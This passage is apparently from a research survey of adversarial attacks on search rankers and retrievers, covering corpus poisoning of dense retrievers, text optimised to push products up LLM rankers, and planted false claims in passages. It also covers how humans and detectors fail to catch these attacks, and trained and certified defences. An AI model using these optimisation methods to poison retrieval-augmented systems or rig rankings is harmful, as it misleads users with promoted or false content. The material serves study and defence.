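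Ben-Tov and Sharif also added ten passages for an invented phone brand and 200 promoting real brands to MS MARCO. The invented brand appeared in the top ten for 76.2% of unseen questions about buying a phone, similar to the iPhone's 75.0%. Ten copies of its advertisement without the optimised text never reached the top ten.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran a more realistic test on OpenWebUI, a chat application that retrieves passages from a user's files and gives them to a language model to answer questions. They loaded it with the seven Harry Potter books and inserted ten passages that they had built earlier with MS MARCO queries. OpenWebUI split the text into its own chunks, which often mixed the inserted passages with ordinary text. Even so, an inserted passage was among the top three results for 65% of 20 questions, and 35% of the answers portrayed Harry Potter negatively. Without the optimised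 text, the figures were 5% and 0%.

### Why some retrievers resist better

The length of the vectors explains part of the difference. Zhong and colleagues note that no passage vector can point in the direction of many different queries at once, so an attack on a dot-product retriever does better by making the vector longer. To test this, they rescored their Contriever passages with cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to zero. The retriever's accuracy on its ordinary task also fell, from 56.7% to 49.8%.

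Retrievers differ in how much an attacker can lengthen a vector. Li and colleagues measured this in attacks that used no queries and aimed at the average vector of the collection's own passages. On Contriever, the inserted passages' vectors had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. On Dragon+, a newer retriever, the lengths were 70.87 and 65.65, a difference of 8%. For the two Contriever models, inserting passages equal to 0.01% of the collection (one passage for a collection of 8,674 arguments) affected more than 80% of queries. Dragon+ and both versions of DPR were barely affected.

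Cosine similarity doesn't make a retriever safe, however. Zhong and colleagues optimised their passages for the dot product, so they didn't test an attack designed for cosine. On all five cosine retrievers tested with GASLITE, a passage made by the attack ranked first for every query known to the attacker. The four dot-product retrievers were more vulnerable on the whole, but on one of them, a version of MPNet, the attack could lengthen its vectors only slightly, and Ben-Tov and Sharif could not explain why.

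To explain why some retrievers that use cosine similarity are easier to attack than others, they point to how widely the vectors spread. In some models even unrelated texts have similar vectors, a property called anisotropy. The harmful messages in their test were unrelated to the queries, yet the average similarity between the two was 0.69 on E5 and 0.02 on MiniLM. E5 was also consistently easier to attack. If the queries occupy a narrow region, one passage can be close to more of them.

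This explanation is less certain than the one about length. Genuine passages lie in the same narrow region and also score highly, so high similarity alone doesn't give the attacker an advantage. The nine retrievers also differ in training data and architecture, and Ben-Tov and Sharif present the link as a correlation whose cause is still untested.

Varied queries also make the attack harder, because their vectors are further apart and an attacker needs more passages to reach them all. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers are more vulnerable on queries unlike those in their training data. Contriever, which was not trained on MS MARCO, was the only retriever on which repeating sample queries worked against unseen ones. They warn that earlier studies' heavy reliance on Contriever makes dense retrievers as a group look more vulnerable than they are.

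### Newer retrievers and retrievers the attacker can't see

Many recent dense retrievers start from large language models instead of BERT. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their GASLITE attack on two of these, Qwen3-Embedding and Stella, and on a third retriever built on ModernBERT, an updated BERT. On all three, GASLITE's passages reached the top ten for every query the attacker knew. When the attacker knew only the subject of the queries, the attack was slightly less effective against Stella than against the average older retriever, and about as effective against the other two. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports that the results of white-box HotFlip attacks varied substantially between retrievers, datasets and numbers of inserted passages.

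Passages built for one retriever rarely work on another. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between similar models, such as Contriever and Contriever-ms, and no successes between different families. Li and colleagues tested passages built for each of seven retrievers on the others, and most of the success rates were 0.0%. They suggest that the passages depend too closely on the embeddings of the model that supplied the gradient. For example, a passage's vector may be unusually long only in that model.

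*SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports far better transfer. Across five retrievers whose gradients the attack did not use, its passages reached the top ten in an average of 64.7% of cases. The rate was 72.8% on DPR and 61.4% on ColBERTv2. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but the passages in this attack are designed to preserve meaning. Text relevant to a query should score fairly well on any competent retriever, whereas there is no reason to expect this of a string of unrelated words built for a different model.

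When a second ranker follows, an adversarial passage that reaches the candidate list must also rank well there. In another test from *SilentRetrieval*, reordering the results with a MiniLM cross-encoder lowered the share of adversarial passages in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%. Most of the passages still ranked in the top ten, even though the retriever and the cross-encoder work differently.

An attacker may not need gradients if the target returns vectors on request. *TROPT* (2026), which presents software for optimising text, used GASLITE with gradients and a random search with only an online interface. In both cases, ten passages in MS MARCO affected 72% to 76% of queries about Harry Potter. The random search tests many words and keeps those that help, so it needs far more access to the target than transferring a passage from another model does.

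### Optimising text for a language-model ranker

To attack a language-model ranker, the attacker adds text to one item's description in the prompt and optimises the probability that the model's answer begins with that item's name. If the name consists of tokens y₁ to y_m, the loss is

L = −(1/m) Σ log P(y_t | prompt, y₁ … y_(t−1)).

For a name of two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is 0.86. Raising the first probability to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.31. Most of the loss usually comes from the first token, because a model that has begun a name tends to finish it. The loss measures only how likely the model is to rank the item first, so a text that moves an item from ninth to second does not directly lower it.

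This loss depends on every other item in the prompt and on their order, so a text that works with one order may fail with another.

*StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines this ranking loss with two others. The first is low when each word is likely under the language model, which keeps the text fluent. The second penalises obvious promotional words, such as "recommend" and "top". The weights are 50 for the ranking loss, 1 for the fluency loss and 5 for the promotional-word loss.

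Their attack optimizes a score for every word at every position, like the softmax mixture described earlier. At each of 2,000 steps, it moves the scores along the gradient and adds a little random noise, so the search can escape poor solutions. The noise shrinks over time, and the attack finally picks the highest-scoring word at each position.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) instead chose real words from left to right. Their attack, RAF, uses the gradient and the language model's predictions to shortlist 512 words for the next position. It then runs the ranker on each word, combines the exact ranking and fluency losses, and picks a word at random, favoring those with the lowest combined loss.

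RAF changes the weight on fluency from word to word:

weight = 2 × (H_max − H) / H_max,

where H is the entropy of the language model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and H_max is the largest value H can take. If only one word fits, H is near zero and fluency gets its full weight of 2. If many words would fit, the weight falls and the attack is freer to choose one that helps the ranking. The ranking loss always has a weight of 40.

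### Conflicting results on the same models

Both papers tested the same four small open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Vicuna-7B. The models ranked lists of ten products, such as books, cameras and coffee machines. Without an attack, the average position in such a list is 5.5. The table gives the average position of the attacked product on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Product | StealthRank, tested by Tang and colleagues | StealthRank, tested by Xing and colleagues | RAF |
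|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1.6 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Cameras | 1.0 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Coffee machines | 1.8 | 7.3 | 3.3 |

Tang and colleagues report that StealthRank moves products almost to the top of the ranking, but Xing and colleagues found it no better than chance. In the later tests, the average rank across all four models and three kinds of product was 5.7 for StealthRank, 3.7 for RAF, and 6.2 for an older gradient attack without a fluency term. Even RAF, the best of the three, gained less than two places on average.

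Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacked product's position in the prompt. They say the earlier evaluation always put the product last, while they shuffled the list. But Tang and colleagues write that they put the product last only during optimisation and tested it at random positions. The papers share an author, but neither account settles whether position explains the difference.

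Selecting the best of several texts could also have inflated the earlier results. StealthRank works on five texts at once and, after each round, picks the one that ranks highest. If the reported positions came from the same runs used to make this choice, luck would have improved them considerably. The best of five random positions in a list of ten averages 2.2, which falls within the range of Tang and colleagues' averages for the four models, 1.5 to 2.5.

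The attack was also fragile. Tang and colleagues found that changing one token could drop a product from first place to not being mentioned. Xing and colleagues add that StealthRank lowers its loss on a mixture of words, and that this improvement may be lost when the mixture is converted to real text. In one of their runs, a book ranked seventh at the start, first after 299 steps and ninth after 999, although the loss on the mixture kept falling.

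RAF's results depend on the ranking loss, not just on the extra text. When Xing and colleagues removed that loss from the second stage on Llama, the average position was 5.8, versus 3.7 for the full attack. Removing the fluency loss instead gave 5.0, so nonsense was less effective than readable text. They report that without the fluency loss, the shortlist changed so much from step to step that the search had trouble converging.

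Readable text can also raise an item's ranking by making false claims. One of RAF's texts says a book won a Pulitzer Prize, and others converged on praise such as "user-friendly interface". Preferring a prize-winning book is reasonable, but the ranker has no way to check the claim. This is a different weakness from BERT rankers' oversensitivity to stray words.

### Transfer to other language models

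RAF's texts transferred well between the small open models. When Xing and colleagues optimised texts for cameras on Llama, the cameras' average positions were 3.5 on Mistral, 3.9 on DeepSeek and 3.3 on Vicuna. On Vicuna, these texts did better than texts optimised on Vicuna itself, which averaged 4.0. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the content of the text, since favourable claims about a camera should raise its ranking on any of these models.

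The effect disappeared on GPT-5.1, a much larger closed model from November 2025. The same texts had an average position of 5.8 and StealthRank's had 6.0, both slightly worse than the 5.5 expected without an attack. Xing and colleagues nonetheless describe this as partial effectiveness. They call reliable manipulation of closed rankers an open problem and don't claim to have achieved it.

Size may not be the only reason, because GPT-5.1 also differs from the open models in training and in how it follows instructions. *Led to Mislead* shows that changes to a document's text can still affect language-model rankers. On the 2019 TREC queries, its attack raised 88.7% of the easier target documents on such a ranker, by 38 places on average, and brought 19.0% into the top ten. The gains were smaller than on BERT-type rankers, which the paper interprets as a sign that the language-model ranker is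 more robust.

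## Whether readers and detectors notice the changes

To support the claim that an attack is imperceptible, researchers mix original and attacked texts and have either people or a program, such as a spam filter, mark those that look manipulated. The result means little without knowing how many original texts the same people or program also marked, and several studies don't report that number.

### The PRADA study

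Wu and colleagues took nine web documents for each of 40 queries and attacked all 360 twice, once with PRADA and once by repeating query words. Three annotators read the 360 originals and 720 attacked versions in random order. They rated the grammar from 1 to 5 and marked each text as attacked (0) or not (1). In a separate round, they compared each attacked text with its original and rated how well it kept the meaning, from 0 to 2.

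| Text | Grammar | Judged unattacked | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.50 | 0.88 | – |
| PRADA | 3.23 | 0.85 | 1.37 |
| Repeated query words | 1.69 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

The annotators marked 15% of the documents PRADA had altered as attacked, and 12% of the originals. In a sample of this size, that three-point gap could be chance. In contrast, they caught keyword repetition 94% of the time.

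Wu and colleagues measured agreement between the annotators with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters here because annotators who call most texts normal will often agree by accident. If each annotator calls 85% of texts normal at random, two of them will agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). PRADA's kappa on this question was 0.49, which implies that the annotators agreed about 87% of the time. Its kappas for grammar and meaning were 0.48 and 0.41. Researchers conventionally call values just above 0.4 moderate agreement.

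The meaning score is the weakest of PRADA's results. Raters gave a 2 if the text was completely consistent with the original, a 1 if it was only partly consistent but a reader could still understand the original information, and a 0 if it was unrelated. The average was 1.37, so the share of ratings below 2 was between 32% (if they were all 0s) and 63% (if they were all 1s). PRADA's average document similarity of 95.2% therefore did not guarantee that people would find the meaning intact.

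### How a changed meaning can look normal

The same annotators found PRADA's documents almost as normal as the originals, but often different in meaning. Both can be true because the annotators saw the originals only when comparing meaning. Without the original, a reader can notice bad grammar, an odd word or a sentence that doesn't fit, but has no such clue that the meaning of a smooth sentence has changed.

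In an example from *EMPRA*, the query asks whether anyone can take prenatal vitamins, and the target passage advises readers to tell their health care provider about any supplements. IDEM added a sentence claiming that children cannot take these vitamins, a subject the original passage never mentions. The passage rose from rank 91 to rank 2. Its perplexity fell from 19.2 to 18.4, and a classifier that looks for unacceptable English accepted it. A reader would need either the original passage or some medical knowledge to object to the new sentence. PRADA's version had a wrong verb form and an adjective in place of "minerals", errors that a careful reader could spot without either.

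Four of the attacks described here had human evaluations, but only PRADA's included a question about meaning. For PAT, IDEM and EMPRA, people judged whether a text looked normal and, for two of the three, whether it was fluent. These three attacks leave the original words in place, but an added sentence can still change the meaning by contradicting the rest of the passage or making a claim that the author never made.

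*Led to Mislead* points out that attackers usually want to spread a particular message, such as an advertisement or misinformation, and that heavy editing can dilute it. The paper criticizes *Attack-in-the-Chain* for this, since that method rewrites long stretches of text and may change the document's position.

### Smaller studies of short passages

Liu, Kang and colleagues asked three PhD students in information science to judge PAT's triggers, using 50 passages for each version of the attack. The students rated the fluency of the trigger alone from 1 to 5, then marked the passage with the trigger in front as normal or not.

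| Text added at the front | Fluency | Judged normal |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4.78 | 10% |
| PAT | 4.35 | 70% |
| PAT without the next-sentence penalty | 3.62 | 14% |
| PAT without the likelihood penalty | 3.18 | 14% |
| PAT without either penalty | 2.68 | 12% |

The query was the most fluent addition but the least likely to pass, so the students were reacting to how well the addition fitted the passage. PAT needed both of its penalties to pass. The students agreed fairly well, with kappas between 0.56 and 0.67. But the study included no unaltered passages, so we can't tell how far 70% is from the rate for ordinary text. Liu, Kang and colleagues also used the same random seed to draw the sample for every version. If this produced the same 50 passages each time, the students may have seen one passage with several different openings, which would have shown them where to look for changes.

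The evaluation of IDEM did include unaltered passages. Two computer science graduate students each judged 32 of them, along with 32 texts from each method. *EMPRA* later used the same design, with 32 texts per method and two annotators. The table gives the share of judgments in which an annotator called the text normal. The columns come from different annotators, so only comparisons within a column are valid.

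| Text | IDEM evaluation | EMPRA evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 50% |
| Query at the front | 36% | 50% |
| PRADA | 45% | 42% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50% | 47% |
| PAT | 55% | 55% |
| IDEM, 500 sentences | 64% | 63% |
| EMPRA | – | 59% |
| GPT-4 rewrite | – | 64% |

Each percentage rests on 64 judgments, so its standard error is about six points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation only when two methods differ by about 18 points or more. In the first column, the copied query and PRADA score clearly below the originals, and the attack by Wang and colleagues is borderline. IDEM's score doesn't differ detectably from that of unaltered text, although a sample this small could hide a real gap of ten points.

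A version of IDEM that chose among only 100 sentences scored 78%, higher than the originals. Adding a sentence chosen to fool a ranker is unlikely to make a passage look more natural. The two annotators had a kappa of only 0.11 on these texts, and the two versions of IDEM, which differ only in the number of sentences they choose from, were 14 points apart. Low agreement makes the average less reliable, though it is sometimes also taken as evidence of a subtle attack, because people find it hard to agree about texts that are hard to classify.

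In the second column, no attack differs from the originals by more than 14 points. The annotators called half of the unaltered passages manipulated, the rate expected from guessing. The test probably couldn't separate any of the methods from ordinary text, although *EMPRA* interprets the scores above 50% as a sign that these attacks can keep a reader's confidence. Even the attack by Wang and colleagues, which adds strings of unrelated word pieces, scored within three points of the originals, with a kappa of 0.01. The fluency ratings in the same study are no more informative, since they ranged only from 3.33 to 3.72 and the kappa was 0.03 or less for the originals, EMPRA, IDEM and PAT.

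PRADA's results also varied between studies. Its altered texts scored 3 points below the originals in the study by Wu and colleagues, 24 in the evaluation of IDEM and 8 in *EMPRA*. Text length may explain part of the difference, because Wu and colleagues attacked web documents, in which PRADA changes a smaller share of the words than in the short passages of the later studies.

### Judges who expect an attack

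None of these studies observed people using a search engine. The annotators knew that some texts contained an attack and were asked to find it, and those who evaluated IDEM also knew how ranking attacks work. Someone skimming a page for an answer would probably notice less. A searcher may also leave a promoted page because it doesn't answer the question, without suspecting that someone edited it to rank higher.

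Annotators may have become suspicious even of unaltered texts because most of the texts they saw had been altered. One text in three was unaltered in the study by Wu and colleagues, compared with one in seven in the evaluation of IDEM and apparently one in eight in *EMPRA*. The share of originals that passed as normal fell in the same order, from 88% to 69% to 50%. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove a connection. On the web, where most pages contain no such attack, readers would have less reason to be suspicious.

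Visitors to a page rarely have an earlier version to compare it with, but a search engine that keeps old copies could look for small edits that coincide with a jump in rank. These studies did not test this method. It would also flag many legitimate updates, and it would miss attacks that were in the page from the start.

### Detectors for repeated query words

The automatic test that attack papers use most often is a term-spam detector from 2009. It gives a page a score based mainly on TF-IDF, a measure that is high for words that are frequent in the page but rare elsewhere, and flags the page if the score for a query exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold is therefore stricter. Wu and colleagues tried seven thresholds on their web documents:

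| Threshold | Repeated query words flagged | PRADA flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 81.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.065 | 93.4% | 11.4% |
| 0.050 | 99.4% | 19.2% |

Liu, Kang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 50 passages with either the query or a PAT trigger added to the front. At a threshold of 0.30, the detector flagged 28% of the passages with the query and 4% of those with a trigger. The figures rose to 92% and 42% at 0.15, and to 98% and 86% at 0.10, the strictest of the three thresholds.

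Neither paper reports how many unaltered texts the detector flagged at these thresholds. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the detector flagged 19.2% of PRADA documents because they had been altered or would flag a similar share of unaltered ones.

*Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark with detection rates for short passages. All four authors had also worked on IDEM. They attacked MS MARCO passages with PRADA, PAT and IDEM, and kept only the attacked versions that rose in the ranking. The test set has 10,065 attacked passages, each paired with its original. Set to 0.16, the best setting for the three attacks together, the spam detector flagged 25.8% of PRADA's passages and slightly more of their originals, 28.1%.

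This fits the way PRADA works, since replacing words with synonyms doesn't usually repeat the query. PRADA's detection rate is therefore low because the detector checks for query repetition rather than word substitution. When Chen and colleagues chose the best threshold for PRADA alone, 0.36, the detector flagged fewer than 1% of the attacked passages and fewer than 1% of the originals. It did better against IDEM, flagging 68.9% of IDEM's passages and 29.3% of the originals at a threshold of 0.16, probably because IDEM's sentences often contain query words.

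### Fluency, grammar and acceptable English

Perplexity filters have the opposite strengths. *EMPRA* compared attacks on passages ranked 51 to 100, which had an average perplexity of 37.3 under GPT-2 before they were changed. The average rose to 94.4 after PRADA and 107.9 after the attack by Wang and colleagues, but only to 50.9 after PAT. It fell to 36.4 after IDEM and 34.4 after EMPRA. A filter that discards high-perplexity text can hardly work against these last two attacks, because they make passages more predictable on average.

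Averages also hide the overlap between ordinary and attacked text. Liu, Kang and colleagues compared the perplexity of PAT's triggers with that of real passages and found that the two distributions overlapped considerably. They concluded that a strict threshold would discard too much real text and a loose one would miss too many attacks. In the benchmark, the best single threshold for all three attacks was 44.0. It flagged 76.4% of PRADA's passages and 45.4% of PAT's, but only 27.6% of IDEM's, which was barely more than the roughly 26% of original passages it flagged.

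Grammar checkers rank the attacks in a similar order. In the evaluation of IDEM, the commercial checker Grammarly found an average of 1.8 errors in an original passage, 2.3 after IDEM, 2.4 after PAT and 5.5 after PRADA. Liu, Kang and colleagues also used Grammarly, which found 77 problems in their original passages, 98 with a PAT trigger and 132 with the query added in front. The query count is probably high because people type searches without capitals or punctuation. Neither evaluation included a rule for rejecting pages based on these counts, so neither gives a detection or false-positive rate.

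Editing can improve a page's grammar, so good grammar doesn't show that a page is unedited. *EMPRA* reports an average Grammarly quality score of 87 for passages that GPT-4 had rewritten, compared with 83 for the originals and 52 for PRADA's versions. The GPT-4 rewrites also corrected errors in the originals.

Another option is a RoBERTa classifier trained on a collection of sentences that linguists had labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. It has never seen a ranking attack. *EMPRA* ran it on 32 passages per method, and its percentages correspond to these counts:

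| Text | Passages flagged, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 rewrite | 5 |
| Original | 7 |
| IDEM | 9 |
| EMPRA | 9 |
| Query at the front | 17 |
| PAT | 17 |
| PRADA | 22 |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 |

The classifier flagged nearly every passage altered by Wang and colleagues' method, though human annotators in the same study couldn't tell them from the originals. It also flagged seven of the 32 originals (22%), far too many for a search engine to discard, and only two more when the passages came from IDEM or EMPRA.

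### Classifiers that have seen the attack

Chen and colleagues also trained BERT and RoBERTa to detect the attacks, using 143,897 attacked passages with their originals. They then tested these classifiers on new passages attacked by the same three methods. The table compares them with the general-purpose filters, each at its best threshold for all three attacks.

| Detector | Originals flagged | PRADA flagged | PAT flagged | IDEM flagged |
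|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term spam | 28.5% | 25.8% | 44.7% | 68.9% |
| Perplexity | 26.5% | 76.4% | 45.4% | 27.6% |
| Acceptable English | 26.2% | 85.8% | 86.6% | 44.5% |
| Trained BERT | 4.2% | 90.7% | 99.3% | 92.5% |
| Trained RoBERTa | 1.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa caught nearly all of the attacked passages, including IDEM's, which earlier tests had found close to normal text, and flagged fewer than 2% of the originals. A trained classifier can therefore detect an attack that gets past a perplexity filter and two graduate students.

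The pattern is specific to the attack, however. When Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only one of the three methods, it almost completely missed the others:

| RoBERTa trained on | PRADA flagged | PAT flagged | IDEM flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| PAT | 11.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| IDEM | 2.2% | 11.7% | 96.1% |

A classifier that has learned to detect PRADA's misplaced synonyms won't find them in text added by PAT or IDEM. Training on PAT didn't help with IDEM either, which is harder to explain because both insert text. The reason may be that PAT's triggers are less grammatical and always appear at the start of the document.

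The acceptable-English classifier did better on unfamiliar attacks. With its threshold set on PRADA alone, it flagged 82.1% of PAT's passages and 38.8% of IDEM's, along with about 22% of the originals. Because it detects bad English in general, it doesn't depend on the patterns of one attack method, but it also misses fluent attacks.

The benchmark's attacks date from 2022 and 2023. *Led to Mislead*, from 2026, fine-tunes large language models to write the inserted sentences, and claims that the resulting text largely escapes detectors and spam filters. It argues that short triggers such as PAT's look out of place to attentive readers. A classifier trained only on the benchmark would not have seen this newer attack, and the 2023 classifiers did worst on unfamiliar attacks.

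### Filtering a real list of candidates

Half of the passages in these tests contained an attack, but very few of a search engine's candidates would. Chen and colleagues simulated the search setting by running each detector on the 1,000 passages that BM25 retrieves for a query, of which at most three contained an attack. They removed every passage the detector flagged and ranked the rest with the MiniLM ranker.

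Attacked passages are so rare in each list that even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. The trained RoBERTa classifier finds 2.8 of the 2.9 attacked passages in an average list, but it also flags 1.6% of the originals, or about 16 per query, so only about 15% of what it removes is attacked text. The perplexity filter removes about 260 originals per query to catch one or two attacked passages.

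Users care whether the filter keeps the good results. The table gives the ranking score (MRR@10) and the average number of relevant passages that the filter discards per query.

| Filter | Ranking score | Relevant passages discarded |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 39.2 | – |
| Attack, no filter | 36.0 | – |
| Term spam | 12.2 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 27.3 | 0.31 |
| Acceptable English | 30.4 | 0.26 |
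| RoBERTa, reads the passage | 38.4 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa, reads the passage and the query | 34.5 | 0.13 |

The attacks lowered the ranking score by 3.2 points, and the spam filter lowered it by almost 24 more. The filter discards relevant passages because they contain the query's words, as relevant passages usually do. When Chen and colleagues tuned the threshold of each of the three general-purpose filters for the best ranking score, the filters discarded almost nothing. RoBERTa recovered about three-quarters of the loss when given only the passage.

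Giving RoBERTa the query as well made it more accurate on the balanced test, where it flagged 0.5% of the originals and 99.2% of the attacked passages. But on the full lists, using it did more harm than leaving the attacks in place. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The originals in the benchmark come from ranks 51 to 1,000, so most of them are poor answers to the query, and the attacked versions look more relevant. A classifier given the query can separate the two by learning that relevant-looking passages are attacks, so it also discards the right answer.

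## Trained defences and mathematical guarantees

A search engine can use a ranker that is harder to fool instead of filtering out attacked documents. In adversarial training, developers create attacked documents and train the ranker to keep them in the positions they held before the attack. In a certified defence, developers change how the ranker computes its scores so that they can prove a limit on the effect of any edit of a certain kind.

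### What a certificate promises

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, defined the property that such a proof establishes. A ranker is certified top-K robust for a query if no permitted edit can lift a document from below rank K into the top K:

Rank(q, d′) > K for every d ranked below K and every permitted d′.

In *RobustMask*, d′ is permitted if it differs from d in at most R words.

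Testing a ranker against attacks can't guarantee that it will withstand every possible change to a passage. A 58-word passage has 30,856 sets of three positions, and with a vocabulary of 30,000 words there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to fill them. PRADA tests at most 20 versions of a passage, so a ranker that survives PRADA may still fail on an untested version.

The guarantee is still narrow, and it applies to only one query and one list of candidates. With K = 10, a document could climb from rank 60 to rank 11, and documents already in the top ten could change places. But the guarantee holds when attackers edit several documents at once, because the proof shows that each edited document scores below the unedited document at rank K.

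### Hiding the changed words

RobustMask keeps k of a document's T words, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a mask token. BERT learned to predict the words behind these tokens in its original training. The ranker scores many masked copies of the document, 50 to 200 in the experiments, each with a new random choice of words, and the average is the document's final score. Beforehand, developers fine-tune the ranker on masked text so that it can score relevance from fragments.

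An attacker's words then appear in only some of the copies. If a text has ten words and four stay visible, a mask hides one particular word with probability 6/10. It hides two particular words with probability 6/10 × 5/9 = 1/3, and three with probability 1/6. In general, the chance of hiding all R changed words is

C(T − R, k) / C(T, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For a passage of 58 words, the chances are:

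| Share masked | Words visible | 1 changed word hidden | All 3 hidden | All 17 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41 | 29% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 60% | 23 | 60% | 21% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 6 | 90% | 72% | 11% |

Heavy masking hides an attack well, but it leaves the ranker only six words from which to judge the passage.

### From masks to a bound

When a mask hides every changed word, the original and the attacked document produce the same masked copy and get the same score. Only the remaining copies can differ. Their share is

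Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k).

If β is the attacked document's average score on those copies, the attack can raise its overall average by at most β × Δ. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the rise cannot exceed Δ. The ranker is therefore safe if the document at rank K leads the one at rank K + 1 by more than Δ.

Suppose each document has ten words, four of which are visible in each copy. The document at rank K has an average score of 0.60, and the next one has 0.10. One changed word is visible in 40% of the copies, so it can add at most 0.40 to the average, which is less than the gap of 0.50. With two changed words, at least one is visible in two-thirds of the copies, so they could add up to 0.67. The certificate therefore covers one changed word but not two.

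A strict guarantee has to set β to 1, because an unknown attack might get the highest score whenever its words are visible. RobustMask estimates β instead, which lets it certify more. Its published procedure picks random positions, treats them as changed, and scores the copies in which they are visible. It never puts an attacker's words there, so the estimate describes the original text. If the estimate were 0.6 in the example, the bound for two changed words would be 0.40 and the document would pass the check. But an attack that scored 1 on every copy showing its words could reach about 0.70 and overtake the document at 0.60.

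The printed formula also wrongly multiplies the bound by 1/C(T, k), the probability of any single mask, which Δ already takes into account. With six visible words out of 58, this factor is about one in 40 million, so a program that used it would certify almost any ranking. The published algorithm includes the same factor, so if the experiments followed that algorithm, the certified rates are too high.

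### How much RobustMask certifies

RobustMask reports a certified top ten for 58% of queries but does not state how many changed words that figure allows. It also claims to certify more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of the text, or about 17 words in an average passage. At higher masking rates, the certificates covered more changed words but fewer queries.

The 30% claim is hard to reconcile with a strict bound. Even with 90% masking, at least one of 17 changed words is visible in 89% of the copies. With β at 1, the tenth passage would have to lead the eleventh by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though only six words are visible in each copy. With 60% masking, the lead would have to be almost 1. The claim therefore depends on the estimate of β and is not a proof against every edit of that size.

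The defence lowers ranking quality only slightly at the masking rates tested on MS MARCO. The benchmark score, MRR@10, fell from 34.3 to 34.0 with 30% masking and to 34.1 with 60%. On the 2019 TREC queries, it fell from 85.7 to 84.5 and 83.6 respectively. The MS MARCO comparison leaves out 90% masking, which gave the strongest defence.

The defence requires much more computation. With 100 candidates and 50 copies of each, the ranker scores 5,000 texts per query instead of 100. With 200 copies, it scores 20,000. RobustMask describes the overhead as low because the ranker is small and can process copies in parallel, but gives no timings. It compared masking rates and numbers of copies only on the small TREC set because testing on MS MARCO took too long.

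RobustMask was also tested against four existing attacks on the TREC queries, each changing at most 5% of the text. The table gives the top-ten results for a BERT ranker. The paper's caption labels these figures defence success rates, but its discussion treats them as attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Defence | Query words | Collisions | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
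| Training on shifted embeddings | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Training on PAT's texts | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| 60% masking | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| 90% masking | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

These percentages match multiples of 1/41 or 1/42, so one query can change them by about 2.4 points. The advantage of 90% masking over no defence is much larger than this, but the small differences between defences against PRADA are not reliable.

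On BGE, a dense retriever, 90% masking reduced the success rate of all four attacks to zero. But a ranker that hardly used the document's text would also resist every attack, and RobustMask doesn't report how well the masked BGE ranks ordinary documents.

Three of the attacks insert text at the front, and the experimenters cut the same number of words from the end to keep the length constant. This shifts nearly every word to a new position. The proof is based on comparing the texts position by position, so even a three-word insertion counts as changing almost the whole passage. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover these attacks, and their results are only experimental.

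### The earlier guarantee for synonyms

CertDR, a method by Wu and colleagues, makes many copies of a page, replacing every word with a randomly chosen near-synonym instead of masking it, and averages the copies' scores. Suppose "car" and "automobile" each have 100 possible replacements, and 99 of these are the same for both. The ranker then receives nearly the same mix of copies whichever word the page contained, so an attacker gains little by swapping one for the other.

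For each word w, let o_w be the smallest overlap between its set and the set of any of its synonyms, as a share of the set. The most that an attack can add to the average score is

1 − o_w₁ × o_w₂ × … ,

with one factor for every word that the attacker may change. CertDR lets the attacker change them all. If each of 58 words has an overlap of 0.99, the limit is 1 − 0.99⁵⁸, or 0.44. With an overlap of 0.95 it is 0.95, which leaves almost no chance of certifying anything.

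Unlike RobustMask, CertDR uses the worst case throughout. Wu and colleagues also proved that the limit can't be lowered without knowing more about the ranker. Because they estimate the averages from 1,000 random copies, they allow for a sampling error of 0.086 and claim 95% confidence. RobustMask's published procedure compares averages without allowing for sampling error.

The table gives the share of 200 queries for which CertDR could certify a BERT ranker.

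| K | Full documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

The rate can rise with K because it depends on the gap between the scores at ranks K and K + 1. A large gap between ranks 5 and 6 protects the top five even if the fifth document could easily overtake the fourth.

CertDR reduced ranking quality more than masking did. On full documents, MRR@10 fell from 44.3 to 36.4, or to 22.6 when Wu and colleagues skipped the extra training on randomly reworded documents. In RobustMask's comparison on passages, the loss was smaller, from 34.3 to 31.9.

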